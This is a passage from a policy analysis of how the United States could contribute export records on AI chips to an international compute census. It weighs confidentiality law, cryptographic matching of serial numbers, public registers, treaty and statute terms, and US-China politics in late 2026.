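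Counting approved chips as delivered could overstate how many chips China has received. BIS had approved about 225,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba alone, but the $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue that Nvidia reported from its sales to China would represent 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

The 2,000 chips still unaccounted for in the example might be broken, held in a customs warehouse or smuggled. The end-use check does not show which, because the officer saw only one site, and even the count there could be wrong. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the smugglers filled a site with non-working replica servers bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment runs and to look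 for altered labels.

They also point out that licenses and shipment filings show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs. BIS does require them of data centers in its Validated End User program, which pre-approves certain buyers. Those data centers report twice a year.

### National totals

In the simplest census, each government would report how many chips it holds and how many it has sent to every other country. The United States could calculate its exports from shipment filings, which include license and classification numbers, and from the reports that exporters must now file on some unlicensed sales. It would need the licenses only to check the filings.

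In the example, the United States would report 30,000 chips sent and China would report 28,000 held. The census would show a gap of 2,000 but not the buyer responsible. Errors can also cancel out in a national total. If another Chinese company declared 2,000 chips it had bought from smugglers, the two countries' figures would agree.

The law would not be a major obstacle to a census, since BIS already publishes country totals. But if Commerce published a combined figure for advanced chips, Nvidia and AMD could each subtract their own sales and learn roughly what the other had sold.

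Because of the Trade Secrets Act, a careful Commerce Department would delay its total for the census, send it in confidence or get the Secretary's approval. A later Secretary could legally stop reporting, since no statute requires Commerce to supply such a total to anyone abroad.

A total for chips inside the United States would take more work, because the Secretary can demand company records only for enforcement. Without a new law, the government would have to rely on voluntary reports from data center owners and chip sellers.

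### Confidential files for a secretariat

An international secretariat could do much more with individual records than with totals. In the example, it would see the license, the date and destination of each shipment, and the officer's report. It could ask the buyer about the missing 2,000 chips and send inspectors to the data center that the American officer had not visited.

The census body would also learn the price and the buyer's list of remote customers unless BIS removed them. The United States leaves the price out of the notices of chemical exports it sends to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and it could do the same with data on chip exports.

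ECRA, Title 13 and the Trade Secrets Act could all restrict sharing US export records with a multilateral compute census, but the Commerce Secretary could probably satisfy them by making one determination for each class of records.

The secretariat's own rules could make that determination hard to sign. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the technical body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC", so any file Washington sent it would reach Beijing.

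Sharing a Chinese buyer's license data with China might not matter much, because the Chinese government could ask the company for the same information. Sharing the address of a data center in Japan or Malaysia would matter a great deal, and the Secretary of Commerce would struggle to explain why giving it to China was in the US national interest. An arrangement like the IAEA's, under which the agency does not routinely pass one country's reports to others, would be easier to defend.

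A later Secretary could revoke the determination. That would stop new files, but it would not bring back those that the secretariat already had.

### Matching records without revealing them

Two parties can compare lists without showing them to each other. One useful tool is a cryptographic commitment, which lets someone commit to information "without revealing it", as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains. The person publishes a short code calculated from the information, and the code no longer matches if they later change the information.

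A comparison of chip records could work as follows:

1. The seller lists the serial numbers of the 30,000 chips it shipped, and the buyer lists the 28,000 it holds. Each publishes a commitment to its list, so neither can alter it afterwards.
2. Each side scrambles its list with its own secret key and gives the result to the other side, which scrambles it again with its own key. The order of the scrambling makes no difference, so a chip on both lists ends up with the same code.
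3. The two sides compare the codes and find 28,000 matches. The seller can tell which 2,000 of its own chips have no match, and it gives only those to the census.
4. An auditor picks some chips at random and asks both sides for the original papers, or asks the buyer to show the chips.

The secret keys prevent people from working out the serial numbers on the list. Serial numbers follow patterns, so if each were replaced with a simple code that needed no key, anyone could calculate the codes for every likely number and look for matches.

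*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a related system, in which devices on a data center's cables would calculate codes for all data entering or leaving, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any code. The system is designed for network traffic, so a chip census would have to adapt the idea to sales records.

The comparison would catch honest mistakes and careless smuggling better than deliberate fraud. A buyer that had resold 2,000 chips could still list their serial numbers, and only an inspection would reveal that the chips were gone. But the comparison would avoid counting chips that were approved for export and never shipped, because the seller would have no serial numbers to list for them. If the lists also included the destination country, the comparison could flag a chip that the seller had sent to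 Malaysia but a Chinese company declared.

BIS's licenses do not record serial numbers, so the lists would have to come from companies. This makes the legal position much easier, because section 1761(h), ECRA's confidentiality rule, restricts the government and does not stop Nvidia from using its own sales records. Nvidia would, however, have to share invoices abroad instead of shipment filings. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes direct reporting by chip makers, which would avoid the rule in the same way.

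A company would need a reason to take part. BIS could make participation a condition of new licenses, but this would leave out chips that have already shipped and those that need no license.

If BIS collected the serial numbers itself, section 1761(h) would protect them. Sharing a scrambled code that nobody can reverse probably discloses nothing, though no court appears to have considered the question. Sharing the 2,000 unmatched serial numbers would be a disclosure, so the Secretary should make a determination that covers them, which would be much narrower than one covering whole license files.

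### A public register

A public register would show the buyer's name, the 75,000 chips licensed, the 30,000 shipped and perhaps the addresses of the two data centers. Journalists and other governments could check the entries, but competitors would see each seller's customers, and thieves and foreign intelligence services would learn where to look for the chips. The proposals above describe registries for regulators or treaty bodies, and none requires publishing the entries.

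A register could also mislead if it listed approvals but not shipments, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's November release did. A reader who added up the entries in that release would make the same error as someone who counted 75,000 chips in the example.

Publishing a register would be public disclosure, so BIS would need a determination by the Secretary of Commerce to release the license data and a separate decision under Title 13 to release the shipment filings. A congressional committee could not keep a register up to date unless BIS kept answering its requests. Congress could require a register by law. A reasonable model would be the State Department's rule for arms exports, which makes countries and quantities public by default.

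The legal position of the four designs is as follows:

| Design | US records needed | What the law requires | Who can allow it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National totals | Totals from shipment filings and reports of unlicensed sales; company reports for chips in the United States | Little, unless a total exposes one company's sales | The Commerce Department; the Secretary or the Census Director in doubtful cases | Commerce stops reporting |
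| Confidential files | Licenses, shipment filings, end-use check reports | Authority under Title 13 and the Trade Secrets Act, and under ECRA if a foreign body counts as public | The Commerce Secretary, for whole classes of records | A later Secretary revokes it; a court blocks the filings |
| Private matching | Sellers' lists of serial numbers | Nothing for companies' own records; a determination for mismatches that BIS discloses | The companies, or the Secretary if BIS supplies the lists | Companies withdraw, or a later Secretary revokes it |
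| Public register | Licenses, shipment filings, end-use check reports | A national-interest determination under ECRA and a separate decision under Title 13 | The Secretary, Congress by statute, or a committee for records it has obtained | Updates stop, but published data stays public |

### How strong the legal objections are

The first objection is that Congress never expressly allowed BIS to send license records to an international body, although it did allow this for chemical declarations. This matters little for a single transfer, because the Secretary can lift the ban on disclosure for a whole class of records, even if a court decided that a foreign body counts as part of the public.

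Title 13 requires a second approval for the shipment filings, which the Commerce Secretary can probably also give. If the Secretary signed both approvals, most of the legal obstacles to a one-time transfer would disappear.

Lawsuits could cause more trouble, because exporters have a better chance of blocking the release of shipment filings than of licenses. If Nvidia won such a case, BIS could still send the licenses, but the census would then have the 75,000 figure from the licenses without the 30,000 figure from the shipment filings that corrects it.

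A company might also claim compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may have to pay for disclosing trade secrets that a company submitted under an explicit promise of confidentiality. Such a claim would be weaker under ECRA, because the statute has always allowed release in the national interest. If a claim succeeded, the government would normally have to pay the company but could still transfer the data.

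The strongest objection is that the Secretary, or the next one, could withdraw the determination at any time. A single count could survive a withdrawal, but a census that supports limits on computing power could not, because it would go out of date quickly. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, countries would have to update their registers every 90 days for as long as the treaty lasted. Other governments would hesitate to accept limits that depended on data the United States could stop sending after an election.

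An international agreement would make it harder for the United States to stop contributing to a census, since stopping would break a promise, but without a statute a Secretary could probably still end the contributions. Present law would therefore allow the country to contribute once, or for as long as its officials wanted to, but would not commit it to continuing.

### Data that other governments send to Washington

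A census would also bring other countries' data to the United States. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body would give the US government every member's register, including each cluster's address and any available serial numbers. If BIS obtained a register under ECRA, a congressional committee could request it and vote to publish it, as with any other BIS record.

A foreign ministry would probably take this risk more seriously after November 2026. The records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released that month named Chinese buyers and covered applications involving Tesla's operations in Shanghai, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The records concerned sales by American companies, so their release does not prove that the committee would treat a foreign government's data the same way. Members of Congress would have little reason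 to publish a map of Japan's data centers but more reason to publish one of China's, particularly if the register showed that a company linked to the Chinese military held American chips.

The risk would thus deter China more than it would deter US allies, and China's figures are the most important ones for a census meant to support limits on computing power. Allies might still hold back some information, for example by sending totals instead of addresses, or data that was already a year old.

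Governments could try several ways around the problem. American officials could read other countries' registers at the secretariat's headquarters without taking copies, but ECRA gives committees access to "information obtained", and an official who takes notes has arguably obtained some. The State Department could receive the registers under a separate law to avoid ECRA's access rule, though a committee could still issue a subpoena. Private matching would work better, because the US government would never receive the full lists, so a committee could not demand them from it.

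Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence sharing, under which a government may not pass on another's information without permission. They note that the rule may bar sharing even with bodies that oversee the intelligence agencies. Such a rule would conflict with Congress's right to BIS's records, so Congress would have to create an exception to that right if it wanted foreign governments to rely on the rule.

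The exception should be narrow, because committee access has been the main way that outsiders learn what BIS licenses. Congress could restrict the publication of records that foreign governments supply and leave its own access to American license records unchanged.

### What a treaty and a statute would have to say

After ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States took more than two and a half years to tell chemical plants what to declare. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would give countries 120 days to submit their first registers. The United States could meet that deadline only if Congress passed the statute before the treaty took effect or companies reported voluntarily.

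The treaty would have to define the records precisely and say who may see them. It would also need a common unit, because BIS classifies chips by regulatory category while Scher and colleagues measure clusters in H100 equivalents. Each record would need the chip's model number to allow conversion. Limiting national security exclusions would also matter, because otherwise each country could leave out its most important data centers.

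The statute would have to cover at least these points:

1. An instruction to send defined records to the treaty body, despite ECRA's confidentiality rule, Title 13 and the Trade Secrets Act. This would end the dispute over whether a foreign body is "the public" and protect the employees who send the data. A later Secretary could not revoke it.
2. A duty on chip sellers and data center owners to report sales and holdings inside the United States, with serial numbers.
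3. An exemption from FOIA for data that other governments supply, and a limit on publication by congressional committees.
4. Notice to a company before officials publish its data, but not before each routine transfer.
5. Criminal penalties for leaks, covering the treaty body's staff as well as US officials.

Congress could copy much of the wording from the U.S. Code provision on chemical declarations, including its limit on congressional committees.

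Smuggled chips would be the hardest subject to write rules for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. If China declared them, it would give the United States evidence against Chinese companies and their suppliers, and ECRA requires officials to pass such information to the agencies that enforce the act. If China left them out, its register would be false from the start. The statute could bar prosecutors from using declared data, but many members of Congress would see that as an amnesty for smugglers.

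### The politics in late 2026

Apart from the legal limits, neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any sign of wanting to count chips together. After their summit in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

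On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the dialogue as under way and expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also mentioned the incident channel and keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Sputnik did not report chip counts among the subjects.

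Experts told the US broadcaster Voice of America, for *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that they expected an incident notification system rather than comprehensive rules. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized the H200 approvals, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. President Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the US technological lead with China.

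A Secretary who sent chip records to a body that included China would also face opposition in Congress. Some lawmakers want tighter restrictions on chip sales to China, and many of them would object to giving Beijing the sellers' records. Nvidia and AMD would object for commercial reasons. The Secretary's power to approve a transfer is therefore of little use, because using it would be very damaging politically.

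A count among allies has better prospects. It would help the United States find smuggled chips, a goal both major US parties support, and the State Department already shares arms export information with foreign governments for similar purposes. Singapore's officials joined the inspection of Megaspeed without any treaty on chips. The count would test whether governments' records agree well enough to be worth comparing, but it would not support limits on AI development because it would leave out China's own figures.

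The incident channel may also test two things a wider census would need. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that made major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Washington and Beijing would need both before they could exchange chip records, and incident reports would be an easier place to start.
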